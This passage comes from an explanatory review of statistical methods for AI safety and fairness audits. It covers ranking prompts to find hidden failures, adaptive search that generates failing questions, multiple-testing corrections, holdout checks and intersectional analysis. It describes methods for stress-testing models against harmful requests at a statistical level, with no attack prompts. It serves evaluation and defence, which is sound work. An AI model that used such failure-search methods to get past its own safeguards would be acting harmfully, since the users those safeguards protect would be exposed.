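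They represented each prompt by an embedding and 35 simple measures of its text, such as length and reading difficulty. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the results of the five-try run. They kept all prompts with the same intent together, either in the training data or in the set to be ranked, so XGBoost could not succeed just by recognising a reworded request. It never had access to the 150-try results.

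Qwen had 790 hidden failures. The top-ranked tenth of the prompts contained 201 of them, or 25.4%. Simple nearest-neighbour rules, which favour prompts similar to those that have already failed, did almost as well:

| How to choose a tenth of the prompts | Hidden failures found, Qwen (of 790) | Hidden failures found, Gemma (of 214) |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompts | 65 | 35 |
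| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | 183 | 39 |
| Average similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 190 | 36 |
| XGBoost | 201 | 40 |

A tester could therefore start with an embedding model and a list of known failures, without training anything. The result for Gemma is weaker. XGBoost found 18.7% of Gemma's hidden failures, an enrichment of 1.87, and choosing the longest prompts worked nearly as well. Gemma had failed on only 84 prompts in the short run, probably too few for XGBoost to learn from. The researchers also tried a smaller set of 313 harmful prompts, but it had only two to 21 hidden failures, depending on the conditions, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

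Even for Qwen, three-quarters of the hidden failures ranked below the top tenth, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

The judge disagreed with a human reader on one answer in five, and its errors are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary test because a single false alarm in 150 tries is enough to count a safe prompt as a hidden failure. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of safe answers would miscount 14% of the prompts that never fail, and the measured share of hidden failures for Qwen was 16%. Some of the 790 may therefore be prompts whose safe answers the judge tends to misread, and the ranking may partly predict those misreadings. The human reader agreed with the judge on all 12 answers it had labelled harmful. The false alarms the reader found all came from another label, for answers that did not refuse clearly enough. Testers could start by rereading the answers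 with that label, especially for prompts with only one or two flags in 150 tries.

### Updating the plan after every result

Broadwater and Broadwater rank the prompts once, whereas Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, choose what to test next after every trial. They scored 70 airline customer-service scenarios for an AI agent by impact, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action.

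Their method is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating successful ones. After f failures and s successes in a scenario, it draws a possible failure probability at random from the distribution

Beta(1 + f, 1 + s)

The method multiplies the failure rate drawn for each scenario by that scenario's impact score, then runs the scenario with the highest product. The draw for an untested scenario can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the scenario has a good chance of being run. After ten successes and no failures, the chance of a draw above one half is less than 0.1%. The full version also predicts failures from features known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment.

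Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared methods by replaying 824 recorded trials. With 50 trials, their method reached 86% of the highest possible impact-weighted failure count, compared with 25% when they spread the trials evenly. A simpler rule that ranked scenarios by impact times observed failure rate reached 82%, so most of the gain was possible without Thompson sampling. The advantage over even spreading shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, their method reached nearly 100% and even spreading reached 81%.

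The score counts every failed trial, including repeats of known failures. Each scenario has six to 17 recorded trials, so a method can score well by returning to a few scenarios that fail often. An auditor looking for different weaknesses would need a score that gives less credit for each repeat.

Testers can also choose prompts to reduce uncertainty instead of collecting failures. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts in a test have at least a chosen probability of a good answer. Their program samples next from the prompt whose result should make that estimate most certain. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it gained little because GPT-4o mini behaved the same way on nearly all of them.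 In many safety tests, almost every prompt has no recorded failures, so past results cannot guide the search and testers need other information, such as the similarity between prompts.

### Asking a person about the next example

Auditors spend some of their effort deciding whether two failures are the same kind of error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and the model may be treating colder places as further north. In active slice discovery, a program proposes the second case as a possible match for the first, and a person checks whether it is the same kind of error.

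Zhang and colleagues tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using slices that annotators had already marked so that existing labels could replace the person's replies. They took each comment's representation from inside Llama 3.1 8B and trained a small classifier to predict which comments belonged to the slice. Asking about the comments with the most uncertain classifier predictions worked better than asking about random comments or a varied selection.

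A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. But in the same setup, recognition of slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about Christians share a vocabulary, whereas people can disagree with a comment on any subject.

A different classifier did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels, but it needed careful tuning. A simpler one reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels. It reached 83.0% with only 1,000 labels when its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into more separate features. Accuracy can make a method look better than it is when a slice is small. If a slice holds a fifth of the comments, a program that always answers "not in the slice" is right 80% of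 the time.

The experiment measures how quickly a program can learn the boundary of a slice that someone has already recognised. In a real audit, a person would first have to notice that two failures might share a cause, and they might change the slice's definition after seeing more examples.

### Writing new questions with a tree search

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes its own tests, starting from benchmark questions that the audited model got wrong. A language model writes a new question and uses web search and Python to work out the correct answer. A judge then compares the audited model's answer with the correct one.

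ProbeLLM has two ways to write the next question. In Macro mode, it looks for new weaknesses by grouping the questions so far by topic, showing the question writer one from each group and asking for a question on a different topic. In Micro mode, it gathers evidence about known weaknesses by changing a detail in an earlier question, such as a name, to check whether similar questions also cause failures.

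The program divides its effort by giving each mode a score:

failure rate so far + β × √(log(all tests so far) / tests in this mode)

The second term is large for a mode with few tests, and β sets its weight. Suppose Micro has produced nine failures in 15 tests and Macro two in five. With β at 1, Micro scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and Macro scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, so the next question is a Macro one. If the model answers it correctly, Macro's score drops to 1.046, just below Micro's 1.051, and the search returns to Micro. Within each mode, the search uses the same kind of score to choose which earlier question to build on, so the questions form a tree.

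The split between Macro and Micro tests varied widely. For Ministral 14B, 82% of the tests based on a commonsense benchmark were Macro, while for Devstral, 73% of the tests based on programming questions were Micro. Huang and colleagues found no ratio that consistently exposed more failures.

ProbeLLM groups failures into "failure modes" by embedding each question together with a short description of the error, then clustering the embeddings. It leaves isolated failures ungrouped. A language model describes each group after reading a few typical failures and a few from the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the audited model answered correctly. These pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad, a common fault when the describer sees only failures. They do not show how often the audited model fails on questions that fit the description.

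Huang and colleagues compared these groups with groups of failures from the original benchmarks:

| Model | Groups from benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and fixed benchmarks, then clustered them again. Few groups contained failures from both sources, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. They conclude that ProbeLLM's search finds many weaknesses that fixed benchmarks miss.

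That is probably true to some extent, but the number of groups is weak evidence for it. Micro mode generates variations on one question, and their embeddings will tend to form a small, tight group even if the weakness is much broader. Questions from a language model may also differ in style from benchmark questions, which would put the two in separate groups even when they expose the same weakness. Between 32% and 51% of ProbeLLM's failures, depending on the model, did not fit any group.

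Five annotators checked a sample of the questions and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct response can count as a failure. Adapting the search to harmful requests would make this problem worse, because these requests have no reference answers and the program would have to rely on a judge. A search that follows failures would then write more and more prompts of the kind that the judge scores incorrectly.

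### What the failure rate means after an adaptive search

DeepSeek V3.2 got 36% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong when the search started from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, DeepSeek got 63% wrong. An adaptive search looks for failures, so these rates depend on how well the search works as well as on the model being tested. Neither is DeepSeek's error rate on MMLU or in ordinary use.

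When testers choose from a fixed pool, they can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose an auditor gives the longer run to all 493 prompts in Qwen's top tenth and to 443 chosen at random from the other 4,430. At the rates Broadwater and Broadwater found, the auditor would expect 201 hidden failures in the first group and 59 in the second. The raw rate is 260 out of 936, or 28%. But each randomly chosen prompt stands for ten, so the estimate for the whole pool is

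(201 + 10 × 59) / 4,923 = 16.1%

The true figure is 16.0%. In general, each result gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection.

These probabilities change during an adaptive test. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. If testers choose k examples from a pool of n, and the jth choice had probability q at the time, the weight for its result is

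1 + (n − k)/(n − j) × (1 / ((n − j + 1) × q) − 1)

The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average result. When all remaining examples are equally likely to be chosen, every weight is 1. Early in sampling from a large pool, an example that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform random sampling gets a weight of about 0.1.

The correction works only if every remaining example has some chance of selection. If the auditor tested only the top tenth, the estimate would leave out the other 589 hidden failures and come out at 201 / 4,923, or 4.1%. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing some examples at random and using the search to choose the rest.

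Weighted adaptive samples can be more accurate than random samples of the same size. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to predict where the audited model would do badly, sampled more heavily there, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This typically cut the error in the estimated loss by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. One exception was a sentiment test with many wrong labels, where selection guided by a large model worked poorly.

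However, the best plan for measuring an overall rate is a poor one for finding failures. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, gives each group tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximate version to estimate a model's average loss over a whole pool. With enough budget for longer runs on 493 of Qwen's prompts, Neyman allocation would choose only 68 from the top tenth and find about 84 hidden failures, while choosing all 493 from the top tenth would find 201.

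Weighting cannot correct the raw failure rate from a search like ProbeLLM's, because there is no complete list of the questions it could have written and no known probability for each. Even a perfectly weighted estimate describes only the pool of test cases, which may look nothing like the requests people send. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations, chosen around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

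Testers need a separate random sample of real requests, or of prompts that resemble them, to estimate the failure rate in use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes an evaluation of this kind, with prompts representative of how people use ChatGPT. To estimate the failure rate within a weak slice, testers need fresh prompts that fit the slice's description. A random sample of traffic cannot replace the search, because it may contain no examples from the slice. If one conversation in 100,000 is a Swahili request about weapons, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none.

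## Separating real slices from chance findings

Suppose a safety test has 180 cells with 17 separately written prompts in each, and the model fails on 5% of every kind of request, so no cell is weaker than the others. Each cell still has a 0.88% chance of showing four or more failures. On average, 1.6 cells will reach that count by chance, and there is an 80% chance that at least one will. Four failures in 17 is a measured failure rate of 24%, which an auditor reading the top of a ranked list would take for a serious weakness.

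Picking the worst results also exaggerates real weaknesses. A cell with a true failure rate of 15% will show four or more failures only 24% of the time, and when it does, its measured rate averages 27%.

Clusters need the same caution. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clustering algorithm divides up the data even when there are no real groups in it, and the resulting clusters can look very different from one another. An ordinary significance test overstates the evidence for these differences because it assumes the groups were chosen before seeing the data. The problem is worst for methods such as Domino that use the outcome to form the clusters.

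### Why ten translations are not ten tests

The figure of 1.6 cells assumes that the prompts are independent, but many multilingual tests translate one set of prompts into every language. Suppose the testers write 17 requests for each of 18 harm categories and translate them into ten languages. In the extreme case where the model treats every translation exactly as it treats the original, the expected number of bad-looking cells is still 1.6, but they come in blocks of ten. There is a 15% chance that at least one harm category has four or more failures in all ten languages. A reader could easily count that as ten confirmations, when the evidence is only about four unlucky requests.

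Real translations behave less uniformly, but the effect is large. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, consists of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten languages, as *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on its 2,500 questions in two ways. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.86 percentage points, and treating each problem with its translations as one cluster gave 1.62 points. The 2,500 answers were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. The adjusted formula is

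SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s is the score on a question, s̄ the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same cluster. If translations tend to succeed and fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Ignoring this dependence can produce a spurious finding. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, the data strongly supported an interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings, they still found separate effects of race and gender but no longer had evidence for the interaction.

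Translated prompts do have one advantage. Because the same request appears in both languages, an auditor can compare Swahili with English request by request, and differences in how dangerous or awkward the requests are cancel out. The variance of the difference between two languages is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so if the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves it. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for two languages. Translations make the gap between languages easier to measure, but they add little evidence about whether weapons requests in general are a problem.

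### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a gap as large as the observed one. Take ten prompts, of which four belong to a slice, and suppose that the model fails on three prompts, all in the slice. The gap is 75 points. The test goes as follows:

1. Keep the failures where they are and ignore which prompts belong to the slice.
2. List every way of choosing four of the ten prompts as the slice. There are 210.
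3. Count the choices that give a gap of at least 75 points in either direction. Only the seven that include all three failures do.
4. Divide. The p-value is 7/210, or 3.3%.

A large test doesn't require listing the choices, because the number of failures in a randomly chosen slice follows the hypergeometric distribution. Repantis and colleagues use this distribution to calculate exact p-values. In the test of 180 cells, a cell with four failures in 17 has a p-value of about 0.9%.

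A permutation test is valid only if, when there is no real effect, any prompt's outcome could equally well have belonged to any other prompt. Translations of the same prompt break this condition. To test whether Swahili is worse than other languages, the auditor should shuffle the language labels within each set of translations. To test a harm category, the auditor should shuffle the category labels between sets, so that all translations of a prompt share a label.

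### Correcting for the number of tests

A p-value of 0.9% would be fairly strong evidence of a real problem in a cell the auditor had chosen in advance, but it is weak evidence when the cell is the worst of 180. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a 5% level becomes 0.028% for each cell. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

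The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The auditor calculates a p-value for every cell, sorts them from smallest to largest, and compares the p-value at rank r with

q × r / L

where L is the number of tests and q the false discovery rate that the auditor will accept. The auditor finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and reports that cell and every cell ranked above it. With 180 cells and q at 10%, the top of the list might look like this:

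| Rank | Failures out of 17 | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0088 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0088 | 0.0028 |

If no lower-ranked cell is within its limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports the first three. It includes the second, which is slightly over its limit, because the third is within its limit. The Bonferroni correction would report only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg would report a cell with four failures in 17 only if at least 16 cells did that badly.

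The list has to include every cell tested, even those that looked fine. The procedure also requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way. Cherian and Candès (2023) prove in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that p-values for overlapping groups meet this condition in large samples when the outcome is binary and the comparison rate is known.

The max-T rule uses shuffling to control the family-wise error rate. Repantis and colleagues shuffle the failures among the prompts, recompute the gap for every slice, and record only the largest. They repeat this 499,999 times. A slice passes at the 5% level if at most 5% of the shuffles produce a largest gap at least as large as the slice's real gap. In the 180-cell test, the worst cell has five or more failures in about 19% of shuffles and six or more in about 2%, so a cell needs at least six failures to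 pass.

The max-T rule accounts for overlap between slices because it applies the same shuffle to all of them. It penalises ten nearly identical slices little more than one, whereas Bonferroni would treat them as ten separate tests. When the rule compares raw gaps, small slices tend to produce the largest shuffled gap because their gaps are the noisiest. A larger slice with a moderate but well-measured weakness then has to exceed that gap. Dividing each gap by its standard error largely removes this problem.

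SliceFinder needs a different method because the number of slices it will test is not known in advance. Chung and colleagues chose alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and the auditor stakes half of it on the first slice, which means testing at a significance level of about 0.025. If the result is not significant, the budget falls to 0.025. If it is significant, the auditor keeps the stake and adds to the budget, commonly another 0.05, so later tests can be less strict. This limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings.

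The order of the tests therefore matters. At each level of its search, SliceFinder tests the largest slices first and risks the whole budget on each test, assuming that most of the true findings come early. Chung and colleagues found this slightly more accurate than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg on census data with known weak slices. The order is a problem for safety tests because a small slice, such as the combination of Swahili and weapons, comes late, and under the standard rules one non-significant result before it leaves no budget to test it.

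### Confirming a slice on new prompts

All these corrections need a count, or at least a record, of what the auditor tried. In practice, auditors also redraw categories, merge clusters and change the judge's instructions after looking at results, and no formula accounts for these changes. Testing the slice on a second set of prompts avoids the problem, provided that the auditor fixes the slice's definition before looking at that set.

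In the 180-cell test, a sound cell that showed four or more failures by chance has only a 0.9% chance of doing so again on 17 new prompts. A cell with a true failure rate of 40% has a 95% chance of showing that many in each round. But if the true rate is 15%, the chance is 24% in each round and only 6% in both.

Setting aside half of the existing prompts as a holdout set requires no new prompts, but it leaves eight or nine prompts per cell in each half. Bi and colleagues warn that a rare group can be missing entirely from one half. The auditor also has to keep all translations of a prompt in the same half, or the holdout set will contain near-copies of the prompts that led the auditor to the slice.

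Writing new prompts for the few suspicious cells is usually a better use of effort. The person writing them should work from the slice's description, without having seen which prompts failed. Paraphrasing or rerunning the failing prompts would mostly test those prompts again. A holdout set works only once, because an auditor who adjusts a slice after seeing its holdout result is using the holdout set as search data.

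### The JANUS audits

Repantis and colleagues' JANUS procedure combines a check against chance with a holdout check. They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5 using three tests of question answering, not safety. One was their own table-lookup task with 160 questions. The others were samples from two public benchmarks: 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which are about long documents.

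JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It computes the gap for each in the search half, then makes decoys by shuffling the labels of randomly chosen properties. For a threshold τ, it estimates the share of chance findings as

(L / K) × decoys with a gap of at least τ / real properties with a gap of at least τ

where L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, suppose that ten decoys and six properties pass. Ten out of 200 decoys corresponds to half a property out of ten, and half of one in six is 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least ten points in the same direction in the holdout half.

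On the table-lookup task, JANUS confirmed six of ten patterns. Five involved long chains of lookups, a difficulty the researchers had built in, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables. When the team randomly split the same answers 200 times, the long-chain pattern passed every time, but one of its combinations with other properties passed only 132 times.

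JANUS confirmed no properties on the public benchmarks, because none of the seven on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2 got past the search half. SliceLine still returned combinations of properties with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, against 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, against 51% overall. JANUS did not test those combinations, so some of them may be real. The results show how easily a search can produce groups with high error rates from data in which no single property stands out.

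A separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split, found gaps of at least ten points for 20 of 34 properties in the search half. Only one property, a high density of names and similar phrases, stood out from the decoys. Its gap was −36 points, meaning fewer errors, but only −5 in the holdout half. The property's p-value was 0.8% on its own but 28% after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests. The true gap may not be zero, but an auditor who reported 36 points would probably have been far off.

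Standard methods did at least as well as the decoys. On the table-lookup task, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six patterns, and the max-T rule selected three. An uncorrected test at 5% selected four, fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg, which only requires the sixth-smallest of ten p-values to be below 6% (10% × 6/10). No method selected anything on the benchmarks.

To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that every finding had to be false. These are the shares of shuffled audits with at least one finding:

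| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, search half | Also passing holdout | JANUS, search half | Also passing holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout check removed most of the false findings under both methods. JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it used 100 decoys for 41 properties. If a property's gap is larger than every decoy's, the estimated share of chance findings is zero and the property passes. If the gaps were independent, the largest of 41 chance gaps would exceed all 100 decoy gaps 29% of the time (41/141). Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut false findings in the search half from 23% to 10%.

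The empty results on the benchmarks are weak evidence that the model has no weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes that each contained one real pattern. When that pattern raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in 4% to 10% of simulations. The true gap in error rate had to be 36 or 37 points in the table-lookup and MuSiQue set-ups, and 46 or 47 points in the LongBench one, for JANUS to confirm the pattern in 80% of simulations. More data would not help confirm a pattern whose true gap is below ten points, because such a pattern becomes less likely to pass the holdout rule as the measurement gets more precise.

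### What the corrections cost in recall

The chance of detecting a real effect is called power. For two separate groups of prompts with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed in each is roughly

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where a depends on the significance level and b on the power. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. Telling a failure rate of 15% from one of 5% then takes about 137 prompts per group. A Bonferroni correction for 180 tests raises a to 3.64 and the number to about 350. Giving every one of 180 cells that many would take 63,000 prompts.

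A cell needs fewer prompts when the auditor compares it with the whole rest of the test, because the rate there is known closely. Take cells of 50 prompts in a test where the usual rate is 5%. An uncorrected test at the 5% level flags a cell with six or more failures. With a Bonferroni correction for 180 cells, it takes ten. The chance of flagging a weak cell is then:

| True failure rate in the cell | One test (six failures) | Corrected for 180 (ten failures) |
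|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 2% |
| 15% | 78% | 21% |
| 20% | 95% | 56% |
| 25% | 99% | 84% |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Even under the strictest correction, the audit will detect a cell as bad as the Swahili weapons cell, but it will miss four out of five cells where the model fails three times as often as usual.

Testing in two stages recovers much of the lost power. The auditor could first flag every cell with six or more failures, which would catch most of the weak cells along with about seven sound ones out of 180. If this flags ten cells, the auditor writes new prompts for them and corrects for ten tests instead of 180. About 233 prompts per group then give 80% power, for a total of about 2,600 new prompts including a shared comparison group. A cell with a true failure rate of 15% has a 62% chance of passing both stages, compared with 21% under the one-stage correction.

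### Bounds for every group at once

Many safety decisions require assurance that no group has a high failure rate, which a significance test cannot provide. A cell with no failures in 50 prompts still has a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate. If the auditor wants bounds for 180 such cells that all hold at once with 95% confidence, a Bonferroni correction raises each bound to 15%.

Cherian and Candès compute simultaneous bounds by resampling, which wastes less than Bonferroni when groups overlap. Their program draws a new sample of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and records how far each group's gap moves from its original value. It scales these movements by group size, keeps the largest, and repeats the process many times. The 95th percentile of the largest movements, t, then sets the margin for every group:

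lower bound = observed gap − t × s / (group's share of the test)²

where s is the scaling factor. An upper bound works the same way in the other direction. An auditor can look at all the groups first and quote the bound for whichever seems worst, because the guarantee covers the whole collection.

The scaling determines which groups get useful bounds. In the simplest version, s is 1 for every group, and a cell that makes up 1/180 of the test has a margin 324 times as wide as a language that makes up a tenth. In the improved version, the margin grows only with the inverse square root of a group's share, down to a minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their experiments. Each cell in a 180-cell test has a share of 0.56%, so its margin would be about 2.4 times as wide as the square-root rule gives. A real weakness in such a cell can easily have a lower bound below zero, in which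 case the audit neither reports the cell nor clears it.

The guarantee assumes independent examples, an outcome with a limited range, and a collection of groups that cannot divide the data arbitrarily finely. It is exact only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 examples and 88% with 1,600. Over the same range, the share of good groups the bounds could certify rose from 4% to 63% at the stricter of two thresholds.

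Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups on which a model performs poorly, reasoning that a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. On the COMPAS data, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, holding the false discovery rate at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which suggests a problem with age as well as race.

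### Pooling information across small cells

Another approach improves the estimate for each small cell by using the others. Herlihy and colleagues started with 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. An error rate based on six people is nearly useless, and auditors often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category.

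Partial pooling moves each group's measured rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group is small. One common version, empirical Bayes, uses

estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − average)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own measurement. In the 9,000-prompt test with one bad cell, a sound cell with four failures in 50 has a measured rate of 8%, and pooling reduces it to 5.9%. That is an improvement, since the true rate is 2.8%. But the Swahili weapons cell drops from 40% to 24%, and if it had only ten prompts it would drop to 11%.

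The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues can also draw on groups that share an attribute. It predicts each group's result from terms for race, age and sex, from background information such as earlier hospital visits, and from one further term for the group itself. It chooses the terms to minimise

Σ (prediction − measured rate)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the terms)

A λ of zero returns the measured rates unchanged, and a very large λ gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, testing each value on data left out of the fit. On the diabetes data, the regression was much more accurate than the separately measured rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate as the regression.

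Partial pooling works well when groups mostly resemble one another or differ in ways that their attributes predict. It does worst when a single cell is bad and the rest are sound. If the penalty removes the cell's own term but keeps the terms for language and harm, the estimate for Swahili weapons requests is the 8.4% that the two separate effects predict. Cross-validation offers little protection because it minimises error over the whole test, which one small cell barely affects. Auditors should therefore publish the measured rate and the number of prompts next to the pooled estimate.

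Herlihy and colleagues also caution against overinterpreting a lack of differences. They found no detectable variation in the share of high-risk patients the model missed, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed the result to small samples rather than equal performance.

### Counting only the certified part of a gap

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called significant excess, which combines the size of a gap with the evidence for it. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. With ordinary 95% intervals, the Swahili weapons cell has a gap of 37 points with a margin of about 14, so its significant excess is 24 points. A cell with four failures in 17, where the usual rate is 5%, has a gap of 19 points with a margin of 20, so its significant excess is zero.

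The score is easier to use than a list of p-values because it is in percentage points and can rank models. But the paper averages it over all groups, and one group with an excess of 24 points adds only 0.13 points to an average over 180, so an auditor looking for isolated weaknesses should report the largest values. The paper also doesn't adjust the intervals for the number of groups, so about nine of 180 groups with no real weakness would score above zero by chance. It does apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when it counts violations.

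The same paper uses this idea in training. Its method, SAFER, penalises a classifier for differences between groups, but a gate weakens the penalty wherever the evidence for a difference is weak. On a German credit dataset with about 16 training examples per group, almost no gap was statistically certifiable. Without the gate, strengthening the penalty raised the classifier's loss to 0.69, the same as giving every applicant a 50% chance. SAFER kept the loss at about 0.53, the level of ordinary training, up to the same penalty strength.

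The gate cannot distinguish between a gap that doesn't exist and one that the data are too sparse to show. A real disparity in a small group can therefore stay uncertified, and SAFER then applies little of the pressure that would reduce it. In a safety evaluation, a model could keep failing on half of all Hausa weapons requests while its significant excess stayed at zero, because the test included only three such prompts.

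## Interactions and added effects in intersectional audits

When an auditor confirms that a cell fails too often, such as weapons requests in Swahili, two explanations are possible. The model may be weak on Swahili and also weak on weapons requests, so that the two weaknesses add up in that cell. Or the combination may cause failures beyond what the two weaknesses would add up to. Researchers who audit systems for discrimination have studied this difference closely, starting from an argument in US law.

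Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, described how courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged the seniority system used to decide layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another lawsuit. It refused to consider race and sex together, partly because it feared creating new protected classes by "permutation and combination". Crenshaw argued that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so checking for each separately can miss it, and this argument is the central idea of intersectionality.

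### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) applied the idea to three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. It tested them on photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". Crossing skin type with gender gave four groups, each with 21% to 30% of the photos.

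All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. Gizmodo reports that the highest rate was for IBM's system and that the system from Face++, a Chinese company, had a rate of 34.5%. No system's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8%.

Older test sets could easily have hidden the problem. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had photos of 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. With that mix, a 34.7% error rate for this group adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, compared with 7.4 points in the new set. Quartz reports that one of the companies later tested new software on a similar set of photos and put its error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5%.

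Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) note in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that the disparities between the four groups were larger than the sum of the separate disparities for gender and skin tone. The two headline error rates alone can't show this because they cover only two of the four groups.

### When each attribute alone looks fair

Checks by single attributes can also miss a disparity completely. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and hires 80 people:

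| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White applicants | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Suppose an employer hires men, women, Black applicants and white applicants at the same 20% rate, but Black women and white men are only a third as likely to be hired as Black men and white women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses an extreme version in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The paper calls this pattern fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it, and reports similar violations in ordinary classifiers trained on real data.

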